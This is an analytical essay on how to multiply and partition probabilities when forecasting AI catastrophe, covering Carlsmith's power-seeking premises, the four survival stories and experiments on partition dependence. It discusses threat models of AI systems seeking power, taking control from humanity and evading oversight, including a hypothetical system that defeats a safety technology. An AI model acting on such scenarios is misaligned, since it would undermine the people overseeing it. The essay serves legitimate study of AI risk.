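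The case is weaker evidence against the method than it first appears. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 75% in March is stronger evidence, but by then traders knew Trump's margins and the state of his rivals' campaigns, not just that he had got through four stages.

### Whether it is a fallacy

Yudkowsky most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used about thirty steps to estimate the chance that cryonics will work. Cryonics means freezing people when they die in the hope that someone can revive them later. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) accepts that people can misuse the method. But he says that his own probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and that he left out other routes because one was much more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see how such estimates perform in practice before anyone called them a fallacy.

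One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that Kaufman had probably still updated too little. His figures gave only about a 3% chance that everything would go well up to and during the freezing. If it did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that someone develops the technology to revive people. Nobody can search for all such explanations and adjust thirty estimates to fit them. Multiplying a long list of steps can therefore give the wrong answer even when the forecaster understands conditional probability.

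Everyone in this debate accepts the chain rule. They disagree about which of the three faults does the damage, and how often.

Missing routes matter only if the result could happen without one of the listed steps. That is often unlikely. For example, a takeover by powerful AI requires someone to have built powerful AI. A list misses very little of the probability if the result almost always requires every step on it, but it can miss most of the probability if the steps describe only one way the result could happen.

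The argument about updating is stronger, especially when someone else predicted the whole sequence. A skeptic who imagines that the first three steps toward an AI catastrophe have happened is imagining a world in which they were surprised three times and people worried about AI were right. In that world, the skeptic should give more weight to what those people say about the fourth step, even without understanding why they were right. One contributor compares this to a trader who loses money on three unrelated stocks in three days. The trader has learned nothing about a fourth company but has good reason to hesitate before betting against the market again.

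Avoiding probabilities near 0% or 100% can greatly lower an estimate. If a claim is 90% likely and someone splits it into 24 steps, the steps must average about 99.6% each. A cautious person who gives each step 95% ends up with 29%. The same caution can also raise an estimate. Suppose five steps are certain and the sixth has a 1% chance. Someone who gives the five 90% each and the sixth 5% will get about 3%, three times the right answer.

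There is little evidence about how often any of this happens, and nobody in the debate produced a record comparing stepwise forecasts with direct ones. One person recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock's team in the intelligence agency's tournament, broke questions into steps all the time, and that nobody thought it made them inaccurate. But this is only a recollection, and the questions had much nearer deadlines than those about AI. Several commenters also objected to the word "fallacy" because it suggests that multiplying steps is itself a mistake, which lets a critic dismiss an estimate without saying which number is wrong.

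### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems will have permanently taken power from humanity, with catastrophic results. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research and strategy, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand how power would help them. His estimate rests on a series of premises, each conditional on all the earlier ones.

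The estimate is easier to assess alongside two other sets of probabilities for the same premises. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives one set in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports the other, a group of superforecasters' median answers from May 2023.

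| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
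| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

Multiplying six steps can produce a high number as well as a low one. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, but much of the difference between their product and his comes from the 5% they gave to humanity losing power. That is not a middling probability, so a preference for middling probabilities doesn't explain why their product is so low.

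Carlsmith anticipated this criticism, warning in his report that people may fail to imagine earlier premises being true, that adding premises tends to lower the result, and that the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. Because of the last problem, he treats his 5% estimate as a lower bound and would raise it by a percentage point or two. He also points out that using very few premises, or estimating the conclusion's probability directly, can hide how many things have to happen.

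As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is not very reassuring, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to make all his numbers consistent. The estimate is also unstable, ranging from about 1% to about 40% with low and high values for each premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10%.

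Soares suspects that most of the original 5% comes from the format. A person who wants to look reasonably uncertain about everything will drift toward 50% on each premise. Putting exactly 50% on each gives 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares put the premises of the three-premise version at 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%. He guessed that the six-premise version would give a lower number, and his quick estimates for it gave 69%.

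Going from three premises to six therefore lowered Soares's estimate by eight percentage points, even though he was watching for the effect. This is one person's rough arithmetic, but it is about the most direct demonstration anyone has offered. The drop is small compared with the gap between 5% and 77%, which Soares attributes largely to substantive disagreement.

Much of that disagreement concerns what happens after AI systems start causing serious harm. Soares doubts that there will be many trillion-dollar accidents, because a system able to do that much damage could probably kill everyone. He also expects governments to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus. Carlsmith replies that much smaller accidents, at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, strongly affected nuclear power policy. He conceded that trillion-dollar damage and the loss of human power might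 be more closely linked than he had assumed in his estimates, and said he was considering changing his probability for the fifth premise. Raising that probability from 40% to Soares's 95% would by itself raise Carlsmith's original overall estimate from 5% to 12%.

Carlsmith thinks a long list of steps is not always suspect. His example is the prediction that a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery, which does require several unlikely events, so multiplying their probabilities is right. He thinks the skill lies in finding how many separate things an argument needs. If a hidden factor links several steps, it should become a premise of its own, such as "Trump is a very effective campaigner". For AI, he suggests the factor could be a sudden jump in capabilities, general incompetence in the world's institutions, or Yudkowsky being right about most things.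 But he sees no reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when powerful AI arrives, so he thinks some of the multiplication is justified.

The superforecasters' answers come closest to a direct test. Multiplying their medians gives 0.2%, but their own overall estimate for all six premises being true was 1%, five times as high. The multiple-stage fallacy would produce such a gap, but multiplying medians can also produce one even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three forecasters consider two steps. The first forecaster gives 90% and 20%, the second 20% and 90%, and the third 20% and 20%. Their products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. But the median for each step is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%.

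The survey also asked each forecaster whether multiplying gave a different result from a direct estimate, but Carlsmith's post does not summarize the answers. The post does report the superforecasters' estimates for a similar question with fewer steps. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. The later deadline and looser definition could explain why this is higher than 1%.

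### Ten steps to transformative AGI by 2043

A more extreme example is an essay that two forecasters entered in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. Members of the judging panel had put the chance of AGI by then at between about 10% and 45%. The essay puts it at 0.4%, the product of these ten estimates, each conditional on the earlier ones:

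| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Industry invents cheap, capable robots and builds them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electric power grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% |
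| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to produce a low number, but they defend their list on two grounds. First, the steps don't assume any particular algorithm, so they are general enough to cover most routes to the result. Second, the two adjusted their estimates for earlier steps. They think a world that has invented AGI is much more likely to build many more chips and power plants, but also more likely to see war, heavy regulation and engineered pandemics. Conditioning on earlier steps can therefore lower later estimates as well as raise them, as when a race among developers alarms governments into acting.

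The possible disasters are the obvious group to check for common causes. In a discussion of the essay, one of the pair said that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century look fairly independent. A critic answered that all the causes of delay should go into one category, because the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War were so closely connected. This disagreement hardly affects the final estimate. If the last five steps are independent, the chance of avoiding every kind of derailment is 38%. If the same lucky circumstances prevent all five, it is at most 70%. Using 70% instead of 38% would raise the final estimate from 0.4% to 0.7%.

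The technical steps matter more. The first five alone multiply to 1.1%, and several of them depend on how much computation an AGI needs. The range that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider 80% likely to contain the answer spans eight orders of magnitude. If an AGI needs little computation, it will be cheap to run and won't require a vast number of new chip factories. Learning that costs had fallen below $25 an hour would therefore be strong evidence that the fifth step was easy too. The essay's 46% for that step already includes an adjustment for this, but the adjustment may be too small. Raising the 46% to 90% would increase the final estimate to only 0.8%.

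The order of the steps can also cause double counting. If cheap AGI, capable robots and enough chips all exist by 2043, then no war or depression has prevented them, so the chance of avoiding such disasters should be close to 100%, except for those that block the last stage of deployment. Someone who lowers the fifth estimate because of a possible war over Taiwan, and then multiplies by 70% for wars, has counted the same war twice. A footnote in the essay acknowledges that another order might make more sense in places, but says this matters more for forecasts to 2100. Removing all five derailment steps would raise the estimate to 1.1%.

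In late 2026 AI systems can do research-level mathematics and complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The first step therefore looks considerably more likely than 60%. The second is harder to judge, because it includes physical skills that people learn over years of practice. Setting both to 100% and leaving the other numbers unchanged would raise the estimate only from 0.4% to 1.7%. But rapid progress on software should also affect the later estimates, since better software can reduce running costs and help engineers design robots. It is weaker evidence about the energy efficiency of chips, which is the main reason for the low probability given to the cost step.

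That 16% lowers the estimate more than any other number. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the human brain, and expect hardware to improve by at most a factor of about 100 in fifteen years. Anyone who accepts the 16% cannot get a final answer above 16%, however the other steps are related. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders challenge readers to find reasonable numbers that give more than 10%. This would take an average of about 79% per step, compared with about 58% in their essay, which is not unreasonable if the steps do tend to succeed together.

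Another critic tried to show that estimates like this are nearly always too low. He supposed that a good forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first step, 80% for the second, then 70%, 60%, 55% and 50%. Multiplying these gives an 8% chance of getting through all six steps without an underestimate. But his argument is itself a long list of middling probabilities, and he assumes the errors are unrelated, when someone who is too optimistic about one step may be too optimistic about all of them. He also ignores that an overestimate at one step can cancel an underestimate at another.

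### Multiplying the evidence

The same mistake can occur after the steps are finished. A forum essay from June 2025 lists reasons why AI might not doom humanity by 2040. It gives a 15% chance that AGI will not arrive in time, a 30% chance that intelligence brings moral goodness, a 50% chance that the most powerful AI will not try to conquer the universe, and so on. It combines these in a flowchart to get a 31% chance of doom.

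The author then multiplies the 31% by 0.75 because past predictions of doom have failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters give very low estimates, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials are carrying on as though the risk were manageable. The result is 2.8%.

These three numbers are meant to be *Bayes factors*, which express how strongly a piece of evidence favors one hypothesis over another. A Bayes factor should multiply the odds of an event, not its probability. Doing so gives a probability of 3.8%. The difference is small here, but multiplying the probability directly can give absurd results, as a commenter came close to pointing out. Since 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 is 0.09, even a reader whose flowchart gave a 100% chance of doom would end up at 9%.

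Multiplying all three factors also assumes that they are separate evidence. Superforecasters pay attention to past predictions of doom, and officials may be calm because they have heard that forecasters are. If all three factors reflect one underlying judgment and only the strongest should count, the answer is about 8%. Even the strongest factor is doubtful, because the estimate behind it came mostly from superforecasters whom the organizers had recruited as skeptics for Rosenberg and colleagues' study.

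### When any one failure is enough

Carlsmith's model and the 2043 estimate are *conjunctive models*, in which the result requires every condition to hold. *Disjunctive models*, in which any one condition is enough, can go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose there are six routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance. The total chance of catastrophe depends on how the routes relate to one another.

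| Relation among the six routes | At least one leads to catastrophe | None does |
|---|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 60% | 40% |
| They are independent | 47% | 53% |
| They always happen together | 10% | 90% |

The 53% equals the product of six 90% steps because avoiding six dangers is a conjunction. Whether a model is conjunctive or disjunctive therefore depends on which outcome it describes. Carlsmith also rewrote his argument as a list of ways things could turn out fine, and got about a 95% chance that they would. Soares objects that this is not an independent check. If any item on the list is enough for survival, a person who gives each of six items 50% will get a survival probability above 98%, just as six 50% steps to catastrophe give a probability of catastrophe below 2%.

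Soares thinks survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. For illustration, he supposes that humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he stresses are not his own, the chance of meeting all three requirements is 22.5%. If any one is missing, the result is ruin, so the risk of ruin is 77.5%.

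Critics reply that each "or" in this argument depends on several assumptions joined by "and". For example, a lack of time is enough for ruin only if humanity would fail even with easy alignment and competent researchers. That requires further assumptions, such as that AI systems will not care about human survival by default and that nobody can correct them gradually. Carlsmith similarly replies to Soares that there is surely some chance of surviving when at least one of the three requirements is missing. If that chance is 40%, the risk falls from 77.5% to 46.5%, assuming that meeting all three guarantees survival.

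The requirements are also likely to share causes. A world competent enough to build a good research culture is more likely to give itself more time. Soares has accepted this elsewhere, and concluded that adding more problems to the list cannot lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He remains pessimistic because he thinks he is unlikely to be wrong. His view therefore depends largely on a single judgment about competence, and less on a list of separate dangers.

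Listing many routes to catastrophe can also inflate the estimate. People who hesitate to give a step a 99% probability may be just as hesitant to give a danger 0.5%. Twenty independent routes at 5% each give a 64% chance of catastrophe, while at 0.5% each they give less than 10%.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) considers several ways AI could go badly and argues that a measure against one can make another worse. Restricting access to the most powerful models and to AI research may help against some dangers, but if the danger is that a few people gain too much power, wider access may be the remedy. Someone estimating the effect of a restriction therefore can't lower the probability of one route and leave the others unchanged. If the restriction cuts one route's probability from 10% to 5% but raises another's from 10% to 13%, and the two cannot happen together, their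 combined probability falls only from 20% to 18%.

Soares recommends testing whether an answer depends on the choice of list by writing a conjunctive case for survival as well as one for catastrophe, then reconciling the two. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to each of six steps toward catastrophe and 50% to each of three requirements for survival. Multiplying gives a 1.6% chance of catastrophe and a 12.5% chance of survival. One or the other has to happen, so the two chances should add up to 100%, but they add up to only 14%. The forecaster then has to work out which steps were optional and which estimates were too low.

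## Dividing the future into cases that cover everything

A forecaster who ends up with a 1.6% chance of catastrophe and a 12.5% chance of survival has left 86% of the future out. Starting from a partition prevents this. The forecaster estimates how likely each case is and how likely a catastrophe is within it:

P(catastrophe) = the sum, over all cases, of P(case) × P(catastrophe given the case)

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an international race to build AI, which would bring a 50% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance of no race, which would leave a 5% risk. Multiplying each case's probability by its risk gives that case's *contribution*, which is 10 percentage points for the race and 4 for no race. The total risk is the sum of the contributions, 14%.

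If cases overlap, adding their probabilities counts some outcomes twice, as adding up Christiano's estimates would. Covering every outcome usually requires a *catch-all*, a case for outcomes nobody has listed. The cases should also differ in how likely the result is or in what anyone should do about it. Dividing the future by which company builds the first AGI gives a valid partition, but if the risk is 14% whichever company it is, the extra estimates don't change the forecast.

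How the forecaster divides the future shouldn't affect the total. If the forecaster splits the no-race case into two smaller ones, their risks still have to average 5%. In practice the total often changes, because people use rules of thumb that depend on the number of cases, and because a case can seem more likely once it is listed.

### Four ways to survive

Most attempts to divide up the future of AI list ways it could go wrong, which skeptics can dismiss as speculation. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, list ways it could go right, so that the skeptic has to explain how humanity will survive. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each premise can fail in two ways, which gives four survival stories:

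- *technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- *cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- *alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity;
- *oversight*: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

"Extremely powerful" here means capable of threatening humanity's survival, and the period is a few thousand years. Destruction includes extinction, near-extinction and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices. It does not include a future in which AI holds political power but people still run their own lives.

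The stories could overlap. Humanity might ban research that would have failed anyway, for example. Cappelen and colleagues avoid this by putting the stories in order and counting each one only if those before it have failed. That leaves five cases that don't overlap, four of survival and one of destruction. The probability of destruction is the chance that the technical plateau fails, times the chance that the ban fails if the plateau has, and so on through all four. If each story has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the result is 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues also give several other profiles:

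| Profile | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper describes this as a gap in the chance of survival, but their chances of survival, 34% and 99.99%, differ only by a factor of about three. The paper also miscalculates the risk for a hesitant pessimist, who gives each story between 5% and 25%. It puts the risk between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%. Five stories at 25% each would give 24%.

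Cappelen and colleagues argue that strong optimism is unreasonable because every story faces a serious obstacle. AI is attracting a lot of money and talent, and no country or company can stop the race by itself. Powerful AI systems would compete with people for scarce resources and might resist human control. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, so even small risks would add up. They conclude that the risk is significant, for example at least 5%. In one argument that doesn't depend on even odds, if the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance, there is at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. Alignment and oversight together would need at least a 75% chance of success to keep the total risk under 5%.

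The paper describes the obstacles as structurally independent, though it also says that conflict between AI and humanity would make both alignment and oversight harder. A common cause like this can greatly increase the risk of destruction. Suppose a technical plateau has a 50% chance, and the other three stories (a ban, alignment and oversight) each succeed 80% of the time in a well-governed world and 20% of the time in a badly governed one, with the two kinds of world equally likely. Each story still has a 50% chance on average, but the risk of destruction is 13%, about double what it would be if the stories were independent. If a ban and alignment have both failed, the world is probably badly governed, and oversight has only a 24% chance.

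The four stories do meet the requirement that divisions matter, because they call for different actions. Someone who hopes for alignment might want people to treat AI systems well and avoid needless conflict with them, while someone who relies on oversight would fund better monitoring. These actions can conflict. In one of the paper's examples, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Without that shock, nobody restrains AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that researchers also plan how to turn an accident, or a near miss, into a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

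### Even odds and the catch-all

A commentary by Grossi (2025), *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but argues that someone with no view about the four stories should give a higher risk than 6.25%. If AI becomes pervasive, the best way to oversee it will probably be with other AI systems, which works only if those systems are aligned. Grossi therefore splits oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't. Only the second kind can still work once alignment has failed. Treating the two kinds as equally likely, he cuts oversight's chance from 50% to 25%, which raises the risk to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%. This is an increase of half, though he calls it roughly a third. He then adds a third kind, methods that amount to a ban on research, which have also failed by that point. This lowers oversight's chance to 17% and raises the risk to 10.4%.

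This result depends on an unstated assumption. Suppose there are 100 futures in which AI has become extremely powerful, and alignment succeeds in 50 of them. On Grossi's figures, oversight works in 50 of the 100, relying on aligned AI in 25 and on other methods in 25. To get his 25%, he has to assume that the last 25 are spread evenly over the futures with and without alignment. But Cappelen and colleagues count oversight only where alignment has failed. By that definition, all 25 fall within the 50 futures without alignment, so oversight has a 50% chance there and the risk is still 6.25%. Splitting a case in two therefore gives no reason to lower oversight's chance below 50%, though Grossi may well be right that people would struggle to oversee misaligned AI without trustworthy AI to help them, which would be a good reason to lower it.

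Adding a catch-all lowers the estimated risk. Cappelen and colleagues mention that readers could add one for other survival stories, and Grossi points out that giving it a 50% chance halves the risk to 3.1%. If the catch-all contained four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk would be 0.39%.

Grossi doubts that anyone can do better than guess at the catch-all's probability, since it consists of possibilities nobody has thought of. People have failed to foresee the uses of important inventions before. Engineers developed the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories was at first unwilling to patent the laser because it saw no use for it in telephones. Nobody can know how the unlisted stories relate to the listed ones either, since the failure of one might make others more likely to fail. He concludes that nobody can defend a single figure or even a range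 for the risk, only a figure that assumes some value for the catch-all.

These objections count more against giving everything 50% than against the model, because even odds give different answers depending on how the question is divided.

| Questions, each answered with 50% | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|
| Will AI destroy humanity? | 50% |
| Will AI become extremely powerful? If so, will it destroy humanity? | 25% |
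| Will each of the four survival stories fail? | 6.25% |
| Will the four stories and a catch-all fail? | 3.1% |
| Will the four stories and four more fail? | 0.39% |

The facts about AI are the same in every row. The *principle of indifference* gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them, but it doesn't determine which row is right. It doesn't even determine the answer for a single list, because giving equal probability to each of the four survival stories and to destruction would make the risk 20%. Grossi acknowledges that the principle is controversial. The formula is just the chain rule, which holds for any list.

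Someone who had a reason to give the catch-all 50% would keep that estimate after finding four stories inside it. They would give each story about a 16% chance if the previous ones had failed, and the risk would stay at 3.1%.

Cappelen and colleagues offer even odds as one person's view and don't claim that ignorance requires them, but their conclusion that the risk is at least 5% still depends on how complete their list is. A catch-all would bring the moderate optimist's risk below 5% if it had more than a 20% chance of saving humanity, while for the alignment fan it would need a 77% chance. The conclusion is therefore fairly secure for someone who already doubts the four stories, but not for someone close to even odds.

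Grossi also notes that a failed attempt at a ban can affect what happens afterward. Research funding might disappear after a frightening accident, and a powerful system might emerge anyway, mostly by improving itself. People would then have to try to control it with outdated methods. He suspects that something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged the research that could have produced safer reactors. The AI might also treat people as a threat if it learned that they had tried to prevent its existence.

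The case "the ban fails" includes futures in which nobody tried to impose a ban and futures in which a ban held for years before collapsing. A single estimate for oversight averages over both, which is acceptable for calculating the overall risk, but someone deciding whether to support a ban needs a separate estimate for each.

### Risks that build up gradually

The catch-all can only lower the risk in this model, because it adds ways to survive. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh doubts that each of the four stories leads to survival, which would make the risk higher if she is right.

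She uses the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between *decisive* and *accumulative* risks. A decisive risk involves an abrupt event, such as a nuclear war, that someone with central control could cause. An accumulative risk builds up as many connected systems gradually weaken, until a shock brings them down together. Vredenburgh's example is a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. The system seemed sound because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, but eventually reserves were too low to absorb a shock, and the system collapsed without any single powerful bank causing it.

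A technical plateau might not save humanity, because AI could weaken politics, the economy and the military in a similar way without any system becoming extremely powerful. If the moderate optimist sees a 10% risk of this kind of disaster after a plateau, and the plateau has a 50% chance, the total risk rises by 5 percentage points, from 6.25% to 11.25%.

Cappelen and colleagues could reply that they define extremely powerful AI by its ability to threaten humanity, and that they explicitly count millions of systems of roughly human ability as a possible threat. If ordinary AI in large numbers could bring down civilization, by their definition there was no plateau. This reply keeps the cases separate, but it makes a plateau harder to achieve, so the 50% would have to come down.

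Gradual risks also weaken the hope that an accident will lead to a ban. A system that is slowly losing its resilience may produce no alarming accidents until it is too late. Vredenburgh recommends something like the stress tests central banks use to check whether banks could survive a sudden shock.

How people group decisions also matters. The precautionary principle is, roughly, the rule of avoiding policies with a significant chance of causing very serious harm. Considered alone, each new use of AI adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so the principle would allow it. Someone who considers all the uses together might reach the opposite conclusion, and Vredenburgh argues that the principle doesn't settle which grouping to use.

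She also thinks the definition of destruction is too narrow. If AI took so many resources that people's lives were barely worth living, she would count that as an existential catastrophe, but in the model it is survival as long as people keep their autonomy. Cappelen and colleagues also discuss other futures under alignment that many people would dislike, including one in which AI controls the Earth and leaves people something like a wildlife refuge, and another in which humanity escapes to other planets. Counting these futures as survival is reasonable in a model of survival, but a forecaster who cares about more than survival would have to split the alignment case.

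### How the list of cases changes people's estimates

Forecasters may drift toward giving every case the same probability without meaning to. In some early evidence for this, *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked experienced mechanics to imagine 100 cars that wouldn't start and say how many belonged on each branch of a fault tree. The tree had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. Another group of mechanics saw the tree without three of the named branches. The cars from those branches should have moved to "all other problems", but that branch grew only about half as much as it should have. People who weren't mechanics did worse. When the researchers split a branch in two, people assigned more cars to the two parts combined than others had assigned to the whole branch.

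A catch-all is therefore likely to get too little probability, whether it covers unlisted ways to survive or unlisted ways to fail. Putting a case into the catch-all hides it and makes the cases still listed seem more likely.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in 1994. According to *Support Theory*, people judge the probability of a description of an event, and two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

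s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

*Unpacking* a general description means replacing it with a list of its parts, which usually increases its support. People tend to think that "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" is more likely than "death from an accident", though the two mean the same thing. If accidental death has a support of 2 and natural death has 6, the judged probability of an accident is 25%. If unpacking accidental death raises its support to 3, that probability becomes 33%. Unpacking natural death instead would lower it.

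On this account, listing ways an outcome could happen makes it seem more likely, whether the outcome is AI destroying humanity or humanity surviving. Cappelen and colleagues may offset this effect by attaching objections to each of their survival stories.

Other researchers found a bias that doesn't depend on reminding people of anything. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) suggests that people start by giving every case they are shown an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes several of the experiments. In three of them, one group saw the event as a single case and another saw it divided into several. The table shows each group's median estimate, with the figure that equal shares would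 give in brackets.

| Event | People asked | Event as one case | Event as several cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decision Analysis Society has over 1,000 members in five years | Members of the society | 12% (20%) | 27% (80%) |
| The NASDAQ index ends the year at 4,000 or below | Business students | 25% (25%) | 50% (75%) |
| The Jakarta stock index ends the year at 4,000 or below | The same students | 25% (25%) | 75% (75%) |

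The students rated their knowledge of the Jakarta index at a median of 0 on a scale from 0 to 10, and their median answers exactly matched giving each case an equal share. They rated their knowledge of NASDAQ at 7, and changing the cases moved their answers half as far. Members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practice this kind of estimation for a living, changed their answers a quarter as much as equal shares would have required, but their median answer still more than doubled. In a separate experiment with shapes flashing on a screen, giving people more chance to learn the true frequencies reduced the bias but did not remove it.

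Another experiment asked whether the next top-ranked business school would be one other than Wharton. Unpacking the alternatives by naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford within that single question did not raise people's estimates, but giving each school its own branch did. This suggests that forgetting the alternatives can't be the whole explanation. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, had tested whether people fail to think of missing causes, are unsure which branch a cause belongs on, or find the tree and its cover story credible. Fox and Clemen conclude that the earlier explanations cannot fully account for the effect they found.

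The wording of a question can suggest a partition. Students gave a median of 30% when asked for the chance that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, but 15% when asked for the chance that the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday. The first wording suggests two cases, Sunday or not, while the second suggests seven, one for each day. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several studies of this kind with 603 people in the United States. Most of the results held up, but the effects were weaker. They found no consistent evidence that wording changes which bets people choose.

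Some evidence of the bias comes from markets where people trade on their beliefs. The Journalist's Resource, which summarizes research for reporters, describes an experimental market in which people traded on the temperature in Münster, Germany. The average closing prices implied a 35.4% chance of 20 to 23.9 degrees Celsius and a 49.6% chance of anything higher, for a total of 85%. When everything above 20 degrees was a single case, the price implied only 70.7%. On average, the gap was larger for financial and sporting events than for the weather.

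None of these experiments was about AI, but a rough calculation shows how the same bias could affect an AI forecast. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports a 5% risk of catastrophe, but the final answer puts a quarter of the weight on an equal split among the cases, about as much as the decision analysts' answers did.

| Cases on the list | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| One catastrophe, one survival | 16% |
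| One catastrophe, four kinds of survival | 9% |
| Four kinds of catastrophe, one survival | 24% |

People could easily lean more heavily toward equal shares when forecasting AI, because they know less about it than about the membership of their own society. A forecaster can guard against this bias by estimating the risk twice, using two very different lists of cases. If the estimates disagree, the forecaster can work out why before choosing one.

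### A map of the doom debate

In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a program for people working together on AI safety projects, published an interactive tree that was supposed to accommodate anyone's views on the risk. The user chooses a danger, such as an existential catastrophe, and a period, such as 30 years. Four questions then divide up the future:

1. Does AI make the catastrophe more likely?
2. If so, does the danger come mainly from one dominant AI system or from several?
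3. If it comes from one, does that system have an internal model of the catastrophe, meaning roughly that it understands what could cause one?
4. If it does, does it expect its own actions to cause one?

These make five cases. The user estimates the probability of each answer and the risk in each case, and the website adds up the contributions. The team also wrongly calls these mutually exclusive cases independent, but this doesn't affect the calculation.

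Resetting the tree sets every number to 50%, which gives a 50% risk of catastrophe. Further splits would not change that, because the average of any number of 50% risks is 50%. In the survival model, the same apparently neutral answer gives a 6.25% risk, because catastrophe there requires a series of failures and the risk is not an average over cases.

The reset also gives the cases very unequal weights. The case where AI does not make a catastrophe more likely gets 50%, and the danger from several systems gets 25%. A single system that knowingly causes the catastrophe, the classic story of misaligned superintelligence, gets only 6.25% because it comes after four splits. Users who adjust the starting values too little will carry this imbalance into their results.

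Drawing the tree did help the team notice that it had assumed a dangerous AI would want the danger to come about. While trying to separate the cases, the members considered a powerful and otherwise aligned system that makes a terrible mistake, and they came to think this much more likely than before. They compare overlooking this possibility to a chimpanzee concluding that a species clever enough to reach the Moon would never be foolish enough to damage its own climate.

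Some of the boundaries are hard to apply. The team had long debates about what it means for AI to make a catastrophe more likely. If AI prevents a pandemic and later contributes to a war, whether it raised the risk depends on what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. It is also unclear whether a million copies of one model count as one system or many.

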